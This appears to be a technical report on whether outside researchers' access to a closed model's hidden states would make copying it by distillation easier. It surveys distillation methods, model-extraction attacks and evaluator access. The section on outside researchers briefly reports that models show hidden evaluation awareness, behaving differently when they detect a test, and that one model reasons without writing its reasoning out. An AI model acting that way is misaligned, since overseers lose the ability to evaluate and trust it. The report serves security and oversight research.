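# Copying AI models from their hidden states and features

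## Distillation, model internals and levels of access

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to shrink models, training a small network on targets from a large one that takes more computing power to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form. In most cases the student learns only from the teacher's output, which for a language model means text, sometimes with the probability of each word. This is output-only distillation. Someone with access to the teacher's internals can also train the student to reproduce its intermediate calculations. *Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles* (2023) gives the standard names for the two approaches, response-based and feature-based distillation.

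A company can also distil a model that belongs to someone else. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). This kind of copying needs only the model's outputs, and it already works. Meanwhile, safety researchers are asking the developers of closed models, whose weights are secret, for access to the models' internals. Whether granting it is dangerous depends on how much less data a copier would need with the internals than without them, and so on how much researchers' access would add to the existing risk of theft.

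### From tokens to logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) briefly describes how they compute. Its teacher model, for example, is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 3.4 billion parameters, 34 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

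The model first looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of 2,560 numbers. Each layer then computes an update to every vector and adds it on:

Hᵏ⁺¹ = Hᵏ + f(Hᵏ)

Here Hᵏ holds the vectors of all the tokens after layer k, and f is the function the next layer applies. The layer first uses attention, which lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of the tokens before it. Each of the layer's several attention heads produces an attention map, a table of weights for how much each token draws on each other token. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. "Activations" is a looser term for hidden states and other values inside the network.

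After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into 32,000 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, the model picks the next token, and the computation runs again with that token added to the text.

### The distillation loss

Softmax has an adjustable temperature, T. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

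pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The standard loss measures how far the student's probabilities q lie from the teacher's probabilities p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and averages the result over all positions in the text:

loss = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

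| Next token | Teacher's logit | p at T = 1 | p at T = 2 | Student's logit | q at T = 1 | q at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| mat | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| moon | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |

Both models put "sofa" first with the same probability, so that token adds nothing to the loss. The student swaps the probabilities of "mat" and "moon". At T = 1 the divergence is 0.117 × 2 − 0.016 × 2, or about 0.20. At T = 2 it is 0.245 − 0.090, or about 0.155, and multiplying by T² = 4 gives 0.62, so the error counts about three times as much at the higher temperature. Hinton and colleagues included the factor T² because the gradients from softened targets shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would change the balance between this loss and the ordinary training loss on the correct answers,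 which practitioners usually add. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits.

A student trained only on the teacher's most likely word would get no information about this mistake. If the teacher sampled its words at random, "moon" would appear about once in 63 draws, so a copier could estimate the probabilities by repeating the query many times. If the provider returns the probabilities, the copier gets them in one reply. Training a student on them, either in full or truncated to the most likely tokens, is called logit distillation.

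Distillation can make a small network much more accurate. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on other digits.

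### The ladder of access

An outsider may receive anything from bare text to the complete model. The amounts in the table are for the Gemma teacher described above.

| Access | What the outsider receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The chosen token | One token |
| Top-k probabilities | Probabilities of the k likeliest tokens | 128 numbers per token, if k = 128 |
| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | 32,000 numbers per token |
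| Embeddings | The vector that an encoder, a model built to turn an input into a vector, returns | One vector per input |
| Hidden states, one layer | The token's vector after that layer | 2,560 numbers per token |
| Hidden states, all layers | The token's vector after every layer | 87,040 numbers per token |
| Sparse features | A hidden state that a sparse autoencoder has rewritten as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary | Depends on the autoencoder |
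| Gradients | How an output or a loss changes when inputs, hidden states or weights change slightly | From 2,560 numbers to 3.4 billion |
| Weights | The parameters themselves | 3.4 billion numbers, once |

Someone who holds the weights has the model and does not need to distil it. For someone with less access, seeing more of the model's output values does not always produce a better copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied an image classifier that Facebook's researchers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained one student model on the probabilities of all 1,000 classes and another on only the top five. With a tenth of the public training images, the right class was among the student's five best guesses 84.8% of the time with all the probabilities and 85.0% with five. For language models, Guigon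 and colleagues kept 128 logits per token, citing earlier work in which the number kept made little difference.

Access at one level can also reveal information from another. All 32,000 logits are computed from the same 2,560 hidden-state values through one matrix, so their pattern reveals the width of the network. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of returning log-probabilities.

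Policy documents group levels of access into black-, grey- and white-box, but they define these categories differently. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access includes logits and limited views of activations, while white-box access means full activations and gradients, plus fine-tuning with a loss the evaluator chooses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also counts the model's weights and architecture as white-box. The difference matters for theft because a developer can return hidden states through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, and a copier can still use those hidden states to train a student model.

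### What outside researchers ask for

Some of what auditors want is just text that the public does not get, such as the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Auditors also ask for log-probabilities, which show directly how likely a bad answer is and greatly reduce the number of samples they need.

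The case for giving evaluators hidden states rests on a newer problem, which is that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The chain of thought often does not mention the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's examination of its model Mythos Preview, which found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning in 0.8% of cases and, using tools that read the activations, an unwritten form in 6.5%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, therefore asks for intermediate activations by default wherever evaluators have grounds to suspect such behaviour. It also wants fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards and, where a developer can suppress evaluation awareness from inside the model, use of that method.

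Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, also reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes its written reasoning a poorer guide to how it solves them.

An interpretability researcher typically collects hidden states over many texts and trains a tool to read them. One such tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a single property. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate tool, which pairs a model trained to describe a hidden state in words with another trained to rebuild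 the hidden state from the description. Someone trying to copy a model would also want a large collection of hidden states with the texts that produced them, which makes it harder to decide how much access to give researchers.

Some researchers think auditors need less access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the most useful kind and also the riskiest, arguing that activations and gradients could help an outsider work out parameters or even weights. Part of their evidence is weak because, according to Jagielski and colleagues, the gradient attack they cite was theoretical and applied to networks with a single hidden layer, which are very different from frontier models. Distillation from hidden states is a different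 method, because the copier does not have to recover any of the teacher's parameters.

When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. By September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies had committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's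 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### What a copier may be after

A copy can be good in several senses, and Jagielski and colleagues define three.

- *Task accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer.
- *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong.
- *Functional equivalence* means that the copy and the teacher give identical outputs on every possible input.

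If a teacher answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, a student that always gives the same answers, including the mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A student that answers everything correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. A company that wants a product to sell cares about accuracy, while fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to test attacks on the copy before using them on the original.

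Functional equivalence is far harder to reach. Jagielski and colleagues achieved it for small networks with one hidden layer, using logits at 64-bit precision. They also proved that some networks only 30 units wide, with ordinary 8-bit pixels as input, would take on the order of 10²⁴ queries to copy this way. Recovering the exact weights from inputs and outputs is impossible for many common networks, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

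Fidelity is also limited, at least for copies made by training. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the student the teacher's training images, the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The only remaining differences came from small irregularities in the graphics processors' arithmetic, yet the two models agreed on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random noise inputs. These were small classifiers of clothing pictures, so the figures do not carry over to language models. The limit also does little to protect the owner of a commercial model, because a thief who wants the model's capabilities has no need to reproduce its mistakes.

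### Queries, tokens and training compute

Copying a model takes queries, tokens and training compute. Queries are the requests sent to the teacher, which a provider can count and limit. Tokens are the amount of text for which the teacher returns something to learn from. A query containing a 2,048-token passage yields one set of logits if the provider returns only those for the next token, and about two thousand if it returns them for every position. Training compute is the arithmetic needed to train the student. For their smaller student, with 123 million parameters, Guigon and colleagues' formula gives about 700 million operations per token, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ over the longest run of 108 billion tokens. This excludes the compute needed to run the teacher. Guigon and colleagues computed the teacher's outputs once and stored them, whereas someone copying a closed model pays the provider to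 run it, by the token or by subscription.

Sample efficiency is how little teacher data, measured in queries or tokens, a student needs to reach a given performance. It can improve a great deal without any access to internals. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on photographs of house numbers, a plain student reached 79.3% accuracy after 250 queries and 94.3% after 4,000. A student that also learned from images the teacher had never labelled reached 95.8% after 250 queries. The better training method alone therefore reduced the number of queries needed at least sixteenfold. An experiment that compares a student given hidden states with a carelessly trained output-only student will therefore overstate the benefit of hidden states.

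Guigon and colleagues calculate that matching one layer of hidden states alongside the logits raises the small student's training compute per token by about 3%. If hidden states did let a student learn from half as many tokens, the copier would therefore also save nearly half the training compute.

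## Why intermediate activations could teach more than outputs

A deep network is hard to learn from its outputs because every output depends on all the layers. When a student's output is wrong, the teacher's output doesn't show which of the student's layers caused the error. With the teacher's hidden states, a copier could train each student layer separately on the inputs and outputs of the corresponding teacher layer, which would split the task into many shallow learning problems.

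### Solving a network one layer at a time

A two-layer network computes

h = max(0, Vx), y = Uh

where x is the input, h holds the values of the hidden units, y is the output, and the matrices V and U hold the weights. Suppose the network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which makes six unknown weights, and a copier sends it two queries.

| Input x | Hidden values h | Output y |
|---|---|---|
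| (3, 1) | (2, 7) | −1 |
| (2, −1) | (3, 3) | 6 |

If the first hidden unit has weights a and b, then 3a + b = 2 and 2a − b = 3, so a = 1 and b = −1. The same method gives 2 and 1 for the second unit's weights. The output weights p and q satisfy 2p + 7q = −1 and 3p + 3q = 6, so p = 3 and q = −1. Two queries therefore determine all six weights. The copier would need a few more queries if a hidden unit came out at zero, because a zero shows only that the weighted sum was not positive.

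Without the hidden values, the copier has two numbers for six unknowns. Further queries add equations, but these contain products of weights in U and V, and the copier does not know which hidden units were active. This makes the problem harder, but it can still be solved in some cases. *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (Bakshi and Jayaram, 2018) gives algorithms that recover both matrices exactly from noiseless inputs and outputs, given a convention for the scale of each hidden unit.

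In *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, Potluri and Aysu compared ways to copy small networks whose layout the copier already knew. Solving for the weights layer by layer, using every hidden layer's output, took 25 to 214 times fewer queries than three earlier methods that used only the final outputs.

The same reasoning applies when people choose the intermediate steps. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) considers a car that must recognise a vehicle in a dangerous position. One module can learn to find vehicles anywhere in the picture, and a second can learn to judge whether each position is dangerous. Vehicles are common but rarely in dangerous positions, so the two modules together can need far fewer examples than a single system that learns only from the final answer.

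### Sparse parity

For some tasks, intermediate targets can keep the amount of training needed from growing exponentially. The standard example is sparse parity. The input is d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, whose positions the student does not know. A student that has found only some of the k positions, even five out of six, still guesses correctly only half the time, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that the student is close.

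Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, study a two-layer student learning this task from a larger two-layer teacher. In one-shot distillation, the student trains only on the finished teacher's outputs. Their method first trains the student's hidden layer on the teacher's hidden layer, using a random matrix to reduce the teacher's layer to the student's width, and then trains the student on the outputs. They prove that one-shot distillation from a sufficiently accurate teacher needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples, while their method needs 2^O(k) times a polynomial in d (d² in their detailed proof).

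The hidden layer helps because the trained teacher's first-layer weights are larger on the k relevant bits than on the others. Each hidden value therefore correlates a little with each relevant bit individually, and this correlation remains after the random shrinking. This makes the student's first gradients larger on those bits. Once the student has found them, it has to choose among about 2^k functions instead of about d^k.

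With d = 100 and k = 6, there are 1.19 billion sets of six bits. Ignoring constants, one-shot distillation needs 100⁵, or ten billion, examples. The number of examples the alternative needs depends heavily on the unstated constant in the exponent's O(k) term.

| If 2^O(k) means | Examples with the hidden layer | Saving over one-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 2^k | 640,000 | 15,600 times |
| 2^(2k) | 41 million | 240 times |
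| 2^(3k) | 2.6 billion | 4 times |

The theorem also requires d to be at least on the order of k⁴, which is 1,296 here, so an input of 100 bits may be too short for it to apply.

Gupta and Karmalkar nevertheless tested this case, with 50,000 hidden units in the teacher and 100 in the student. The student trained on the teacher's hidden layer for 500,000 steps, then on its outputs, and learned the task by about a million steps. The one-shot student had made no significant progress after two million. Their method did about as well as progressive distillation, in which the student also learns from copies of the teacher saved partway through the teacher's training.

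The lower bound of d^(k−1), from *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), applies only to learners that work from averages over many examples, as gradient descent does. Far fewer labeled examples contain enough information to identify the six bits. Each label gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can usually find the bits from a little over a hundred random examples.

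The bound also assumes random inputs. A copier who can choose the inputs needs only 101 queries, one for a starting input and 100 for versions of it with a single bit flipped. The label changes exactly when the flipped bit is one of the six. People who query a commercial model choose their inputs, so the exponential gap does not directly apply to them.

A less accurate teacher also narrows the gap. An imperfect teacher's outputs can still correlate slightly with the individual relevant bits, and a student can detect a correlation of size ε with about 1/ε² examples. For a teacher with a loss of about 0.01, the full statement of Gupta and Karmalkar's theorem guarantees only that one-shot distillation needs at least about 10,000 examples, fewer than the estimate for the hidden-layer method. The ten-billion figure requires a loss of about 0.00001.

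Learning from labels alone can take much less training than the formula suggests. Panigrahi and colleagues' teacher, also with 50,000 hidden units, learned the task after about ten million steps with one fresh example each, because a wide network in effect searches many combinations of bits in parallel. A copier with an equally wide student could probably learn as quickly from the teacher's answers. That is about ten times the training the narrow student needed with the hidden layer, so using the hidden layer would still give a useful reduction, but one far smaller than 15,600 times.

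In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) separates the information needed to copy a model from the computation needed to use that information. He proves that if the copier has the entire teacher, including its weights, and a student of the chosen type can imitate it perfectly, the copier needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε example inputs. Here ε is the share of inputs on which the student may disagree with the teacher, and δ is the chance of failure. At 1% for both, that is about 460 examples, regardless of the teacher's size. The theorem does not give an efficient way to find the student.

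Boix-Adserà gives an efficient method for the special case of a network that has learned a decision tree and whose hidden values represent each of the tree's intermediate steps linearly. The method extracts the tree in polynomial time on uniformly random inputs. The best earlier guarantee for learning from random examples was d^O(log s), where s is the size of the tree. The best one for a copier who could choose queries was already about d² × s^O(log log s), which is close to polynomial because log log s grows so slowly. As with parity, access to hidden values is a much bigger improvement over random examples than over chosen queries.

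### The language-modelling experiments

Gupta and Karmalkar also tested their method on BERT models, transformers that learn to fill in missing words. They first used artificial text from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by repeatedly replacing one symbol with several others. The teacher and student both had four layers, but each hidden state had 256 numbers in the teacher and 64 in the student. In runs of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the student did better when it trained on successively deeper layers before the outputs than when it learned by one-shot distillation.

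A later experiment used Wikipedia text. The teacher and student each had twelve layers, with hidden states of 768 numbers in the teacher and 256 in the student. The student spent 7,500 of its 24,000 training steps matching four of the teacher's layers in turn, and ended up clearly more accurate at filling in missing words than the one-shot student.

These experiments do not show that hidden states work better than logits. Gupta and Karmalkar set the teacher's temperature to 10⁻⁴ for the grammar and 10⁻²⁰ for Wikipedia, which puts nearly all the probability on a single token. Their one-shot student therefore learned from something close to the teacher's top choice, without the small probabilities that make logit distillation effective. Guigon and colleagues compared hidden states with logits at ordinary temperatures, in a much larger language model, and found no consistent gain on downstream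 tasks.

### What the logits already reveal

Hidden states contain many more numbers than the outputs people normally see, but more numbers are not necessarily more information. This is easiest to show for the last layer, where one matrix turns the final hidden state into the logits:

ℓ = Wh

Here h holds the D numbers of the final hidden state (2,560 in the Gemma teacher), and the output matrix W has one row for each token. Pick D tokens whose rows in W are linearly independent, and call those rows W_S and their logits ℓ_S. Then W_S is a square matrix with an inverse, and

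h = W_S⁻¹ ℓ_S

Anyone who has W can therefore calculate the final hidden state from the logits. Someone who does not have W still has ℓ_S, which is the hidden state multiplied by a fixed, invertible matrix. In hidden-state distillation, the student usually matches the teacher through a regressor, a small trained map between the two models' hidden states. A linear regressor can absorb the unknown matrix. Full logits therefore give the student the same target as the final hidden state, although the loss may weight its directions differently. (Many models rescale the final hidden state before multiplying it by W, in which case the logits reveal the rescaled version.)

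Log-probabilities work just as well. Each one is a logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, so subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r removes that quantity:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Here wᵢ is token i's row in W. The copier needs D + 1 log-probabilities, or 2,561 for the Gemma teacher.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved this result in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* and tested it by training a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from another model's outputs. An earlier method, using the full log-probabilities for one token, exactly reconstructed 17.0% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, while theirs reconstructed 24.3% using the compressed version. For the base Llama 2 model, the figures were 26.6% and 27.0%, so the compression lost nothing that mattered for this task. They used about a hundred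 more tokens than the minimum because some rows of W are nearly dependent on one another.

The relation can also reveal W itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that someone who can see the full logits can recover the output matrix, though not the layers below it.

A copier who gets only a truncated list of 128 probabilities cannot work out the 2,560 values of the final hidden state, so seeing that state would give them new information. It may not help much, since students were found earlier to learn about equally well however many logits they receive.

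If the provider returns full logits, any additional signal has to come from earlier layers. The hidden states in those layers are computed from the input and preserve much of it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accordingly treats recovering a text from its final hidden states as a problem with exactly one correct answer. A hidden state can therefore preserve the exact wording of a passage even where the wording doesn't affect what the model does next. But the copier already has the input and needs to learn how the teacher turns it into an answer, which only part of each hidden state bears on.

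A student that tries to match the teacher's whole hidden state may waste effort on parts that the teacher's later layers don't use. Guigon and colleagues' smaller student has hidden states of 640 numbers, so a linear regressor can reproduce at most 640 of the teacher's 2,560 dimensions. A squared-error loss favours the dimensions that vary most, whether or not the later layers use them.

One of Gupta and Karmalkar's experiments shows that training on a richer target can make a student worse. Their artificial grammar has fewer than five tokens, so there are too few logits to determine a hidden state of 256 numbers, and the last hidden layer contains more information than the output. Yet a student that spent 2,700 of its 6,000 steps matching only that layer did worse than one trained on outputs throughout. A student that spread 2,700 steps over three layers did better than both. Gupta and Karmalkar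 suggest that the single-layer student's lower layers overfitted to the teacher's upper ones. The benefit seems to come from matching the layers in order, from simple features to complex ones, which a researcher who receives only one layer could not do.

### Where language models depart from the theory

In the two-layer example, the copier could read every hidden unit. A transformer's hidden states reveal less, because the feed-forward network inside each layer is itself a two-layer network whose middle values do not appear in the hidden state. Even with the hidden states after all 34 of the Gemma teacher's layers, a copier would still face 34 problems of the kind Bakshi and Jayaram studied, with attention added to each. With only the hidden states after the middle layer, it would have two problems, each 17 layers deep.

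Some layers are also harder to restore than others. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) erased one layer of a trained network and measured how much retraining it took to restore its performance. The amount depended more on the layer's type and position than on its number of parameters.

Both the two-layer example and Gupta and Karmalkar's method assume that the student has as many layers as the teacher, so that each student layer has an obvious counterpart. Guigon and colleagues' smaller student has 18 layers and the teacher has 34, so someone has to decide which layers to pair. The hidden values also differ in scale. Halfway up the network, their mean square was about 300,000 in the teacher and 100,000 in a trained model of the student's design, so Guigon and colleagues rescaled both before comparing them. If the student's layers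 are trained separately, errors can also build up when they are put together, because each layer then receives the slightly wrong output of the one before it.

The parity student also starts from random weights, with no information about which bits matter. Someone copying a frontier model would more likely start from a capable model that has already learned many useful features from public text. The teacher's hidden states would spare that model only the search for features it still lacks, and the two models may represent their shared features quite differently.

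Language is also easier to learn gradually than parity, where getting five bits out of six right does not help. Panigrahi and colleagues found that BERT models first rely on neighbouring words and only later use longer passages, so ordinary text already contains easier problems that lead to harder ones. Their students still became more accurate when they also learned from copies of the teacher saved early in its training, so ordinary text does not provide everything a student could use.

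Text can also supply intermediate steps directly. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learning from a model's chain of thought with learning from only its final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, a learner given only final answers needs a number of examples proportional to the number of steps. For some simple models, learning from final answers is computationally hard even though learning each step is easy. This is the layer-splitting argument with written steps in place of hidden layers. A copier who can read a teacher's full reasoning may therefore already have some of the benefit that the theory attributes to hidden states.

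## Hint training and attention transfer in vision networks

Most early experiments with hidden-layer targets used image classifiers, and the researchers wanted to shrink networks they already owned. The usual classifier was a convolutional network, which turns a picture into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers called channels. Each layer computes a new grid from the one before. Each grid corresponds to a transformer's hidden states at one layer, with one vector per cell instead of one per token. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Each contains 60,000 small colour pictures, 50,000 of them for training.

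### FitNets

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted students that were thinner than their teacher but deeper. Such networks were hard to train at the time, so they used the teacher's hidden layer to give the student a better starting point:

1. Choose a layer of the trained teacher, the hint layer, usually near the middle.
2. Choose a layer of the student, the guided layer, also near the middle.
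3. Add a regressor that converts the guided layer's output to the size of the hint layer's.
4. Train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer until the converted output matches the hint.
5. Drop the regressor and train the whole student on the correct labels and the teacher's softened outputs.

The loss in step 4 is

loss = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

Here u(x) is the hint layer's output for picture x, v(x) is the guided layer's output and r is the regressor. The regressor can easily become larger than the student. Suppose both outputs are 8-by-8 grids, with 192 channels in the teacher and 64 in the student. A regressor that connected every student value to every teacher value would have about 50 million weights. Romero and colleagues used a convolutional regressor, which applies the same small map at every cell and would need only 64 × 192 = 12,288 weights here.

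On CIFAR-10, Romero and colleagues' five-layer teacher had about 9 million parameters and 90.18% accuracy. An 11-layer student with 862,000 parameters, about a tenth as many, reached 91.06%. This does not show how much the hidden layer contributed, because the student also learned from the labels and the teacher's outputs and was more than twice as deep. The researchers compared hints directly with output-only distillation on other students. The table gives the share of pictures each student got wrong.

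| Student | Output-only distillation | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 10.55% | 9.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.65% | 0.51% |
| Face detection, smaller student | 4.58% | 2.55% |
| Face detection, larger student | 1.95% | 1.85% |

On the digits, the same student made about 190 errors in 10,000 when it learned from labels alone. Adding the teacher's outputs to its training removed 125 of these errors, and adding the hints removed another 14. Only the smaller face detector gained much from the hints.

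Hints made the most difference to how deep a student could be. With a limit of 30 million multiplications per image, Romero and colleagues could train networks of up to five layers on labels alone, seven with the teacher's outputs and 13 with hints. Engineers have since found other ways to train deep networks, such as residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The problem that FitNets solved best is therefore much less important today.

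### Attention transfer

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, gave the student a simpler target than a whole layer. They squared every number in the layer's grid and added up the squares in each cell. This produces a map, with one number per cell, of where in the picture the network responds most strongly. In a face-recognition network, for example, the map of a middle layer is highest around the eyes, nose and lips.

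If A_c is the grid of values in channel c, the map is

Q = Σ_c A_c²

The student's loss then adds a term for each pair of matched layers j:

loss = L + (β/2) × Σⱼ ‖ Sⱼ/‖Sⱼ‖ − Tⱼ/‖Tⱼ‖ ‖

L is the ordinary loss on the labels, Sⱼ and Tⱼ are the student's and teacher's maps written as vectors, and β sets the weight of the new term. Dividing each map by its length makes the comparison independent of the size of the activations. The example below has a grid of four cells, with three channels in the teacher and two in the student.

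| Cell | Teacher's values | Sum of squares | Divided by 9 | Student's values | Sum of squares | Divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2, 2, 0 | 8 | 0.889 | 2, 0 | 4 | 0.667 |
| Top right | 0, 2, 0 | 4 | 0.444 | 0, 2 | 4 | 0.667 |
| Bottom left | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.111 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.333 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The length of the teacher's map is √(8² + 4² + 1²) = 9, and the student's is 6. The normalised maps differ by 0.222 in three cells, so the distance between them is 0.222 × √3 = 0.385. The loss pushes the student to respond more strongly at the top left and less strongly in the next two cells. It needs no regressor, because the maps are the same size whatever the number of channels. However, the map does not show which channels were active. For example, teacher values of 0, 2, 2 at the top left would also have given 8.

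The attention map used in attention transfer is a summary computed from a layer's activations, with one number per location. Despite the shared name, it differs from a transformer's attention map, whose weights control how information moves between tokens while the network runs. A vision map with four locations has four numbers, whereas a transformer's attention map for four tokens has 16 per head. Anyone who has a layer's activations can compute the vision map, but the hidden states between a transformer's layers do not include its attention weights.

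Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested four pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. They also matched full layers through a regressor, much as in FitNets. The table shows the error rates in per cent.

| Parameters, student and teacher | Labels only | Outputs | Full layer | Map | Outputs and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1 million | 9.38 | 8.55 | 9.05 | 8.93 | 8.33 |
| 0.2 and 0.7 million | 8.77 | 7.41 | 8.51 | 7.93 | 7.51 |
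| 0.2 and 0.6 million | 8.77 | 8.39 | 8.62 | 8.25 | 8.01 |
| 0.7 and 2.2 million | 6.31 | 6.08 | 6.24 | 5.85 | 5.71 |

Matching the full layer helped least in every teacher-student pair, although it gives the student far more numbers than the attention map does. For a copier who already has the outputs, adding the map reduced the error by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three pairs and increased it by 0.1 in the fourth. In the second pair, matching the map of a single group of layers worked nearly as well as matching all three, with errors between 7.96% and 8.11% compared with 7.93%.

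The advantage of matching features over matching outputs may also depend on the number of classes. *Like What You Like* (2017) compared several ways of matching layers and found that plain output distillation was best on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes this to the larger number of classes, which lets the teacher's probabilities contain more detail about how pictures within a class differ. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so by this reasoning its logits should be an even stronger alternative to hidden states.

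### Training on few pictures

All these students learned from a full training set. Hidden layers help much more when teacher data is scarce, which is the case that matters more to a copier. In *Variational Information Distillation for Knowledge Transfer*, Ahn, Damianou and colleagues (2019) trained one student design on sets of 100 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures per class. The teacher had learned from all 5,000.

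Their method, VID, also keeps a small student from wasting capacity on channels that are hard to reproduce. It learns a spread σ for each channel, and each value adds to the loss

ln σ + (t − m)²/(2σ²)

Here t is the teacher's value and m is the prediction made from the student's layer. If the prediction is off by 2 and σ = 1, the loss is 2. Raising σ to 2 lowers the loss to about 1.19 and cuts the gradient passed to the student to a quarter, so channels that the student cannot predict soon have little effect on its training. FitNets is equivalent to fixing σ at 1 for every channel and using a simple linear prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

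| Pictures per class | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.72 | 84.67 | 79.63 | 58.84 |
| Outputs | 91.27 | 86.11 | 82.23 | 64.24 |
| FitNets-style matching | 90.64 | 84.78 | 80.73 | 68.90 |
| Attention transfer | 91.60 | 87.26 | 84.94 | 73.40 |
| VID | 91.85 | 89.73 | 88.09 | 81.59 |
| VID's lead over outputs | 0.58 | 3.62 | 5.86 | 17.35 |

The 17-point lead looks smaller when measured in data. With 100 pictures per class, VID did about as well as output distillation with 500. By logarithmic interpolation between the output-only scores, output distillation would need about 4.7 times as many pictures to match VID at 100 pictures per class, 3.7 times as many at 500 and 3.1 times as many at 1,000. FitNets-style matching did worse than output distillation except at 100 pictures per class.

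The saving from using hidden layers is probably smaller for language models. A CIFAR-10 classifier returns only ten probabilities for a whole picture, while its hidden layers hold a vector for every position in the feature map. A language model can return thousands of logits for every token in a passage, so its outputs already carry much more information than the classifier's.

The comparison also limits both students to the same few pictures. Someone copying a model through an interface can make few queries but usually has plenty of inputs that were never given to the teacher, and such inputs greatly reduced the number of queries that Jagielski and colleagues' student needed. Ahn and colleagues' table includes no method designed to distill from few pictures and final predictions alone, though researchers continue to improve such methods, for example in *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot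 Knowledge Distillation* (2026).

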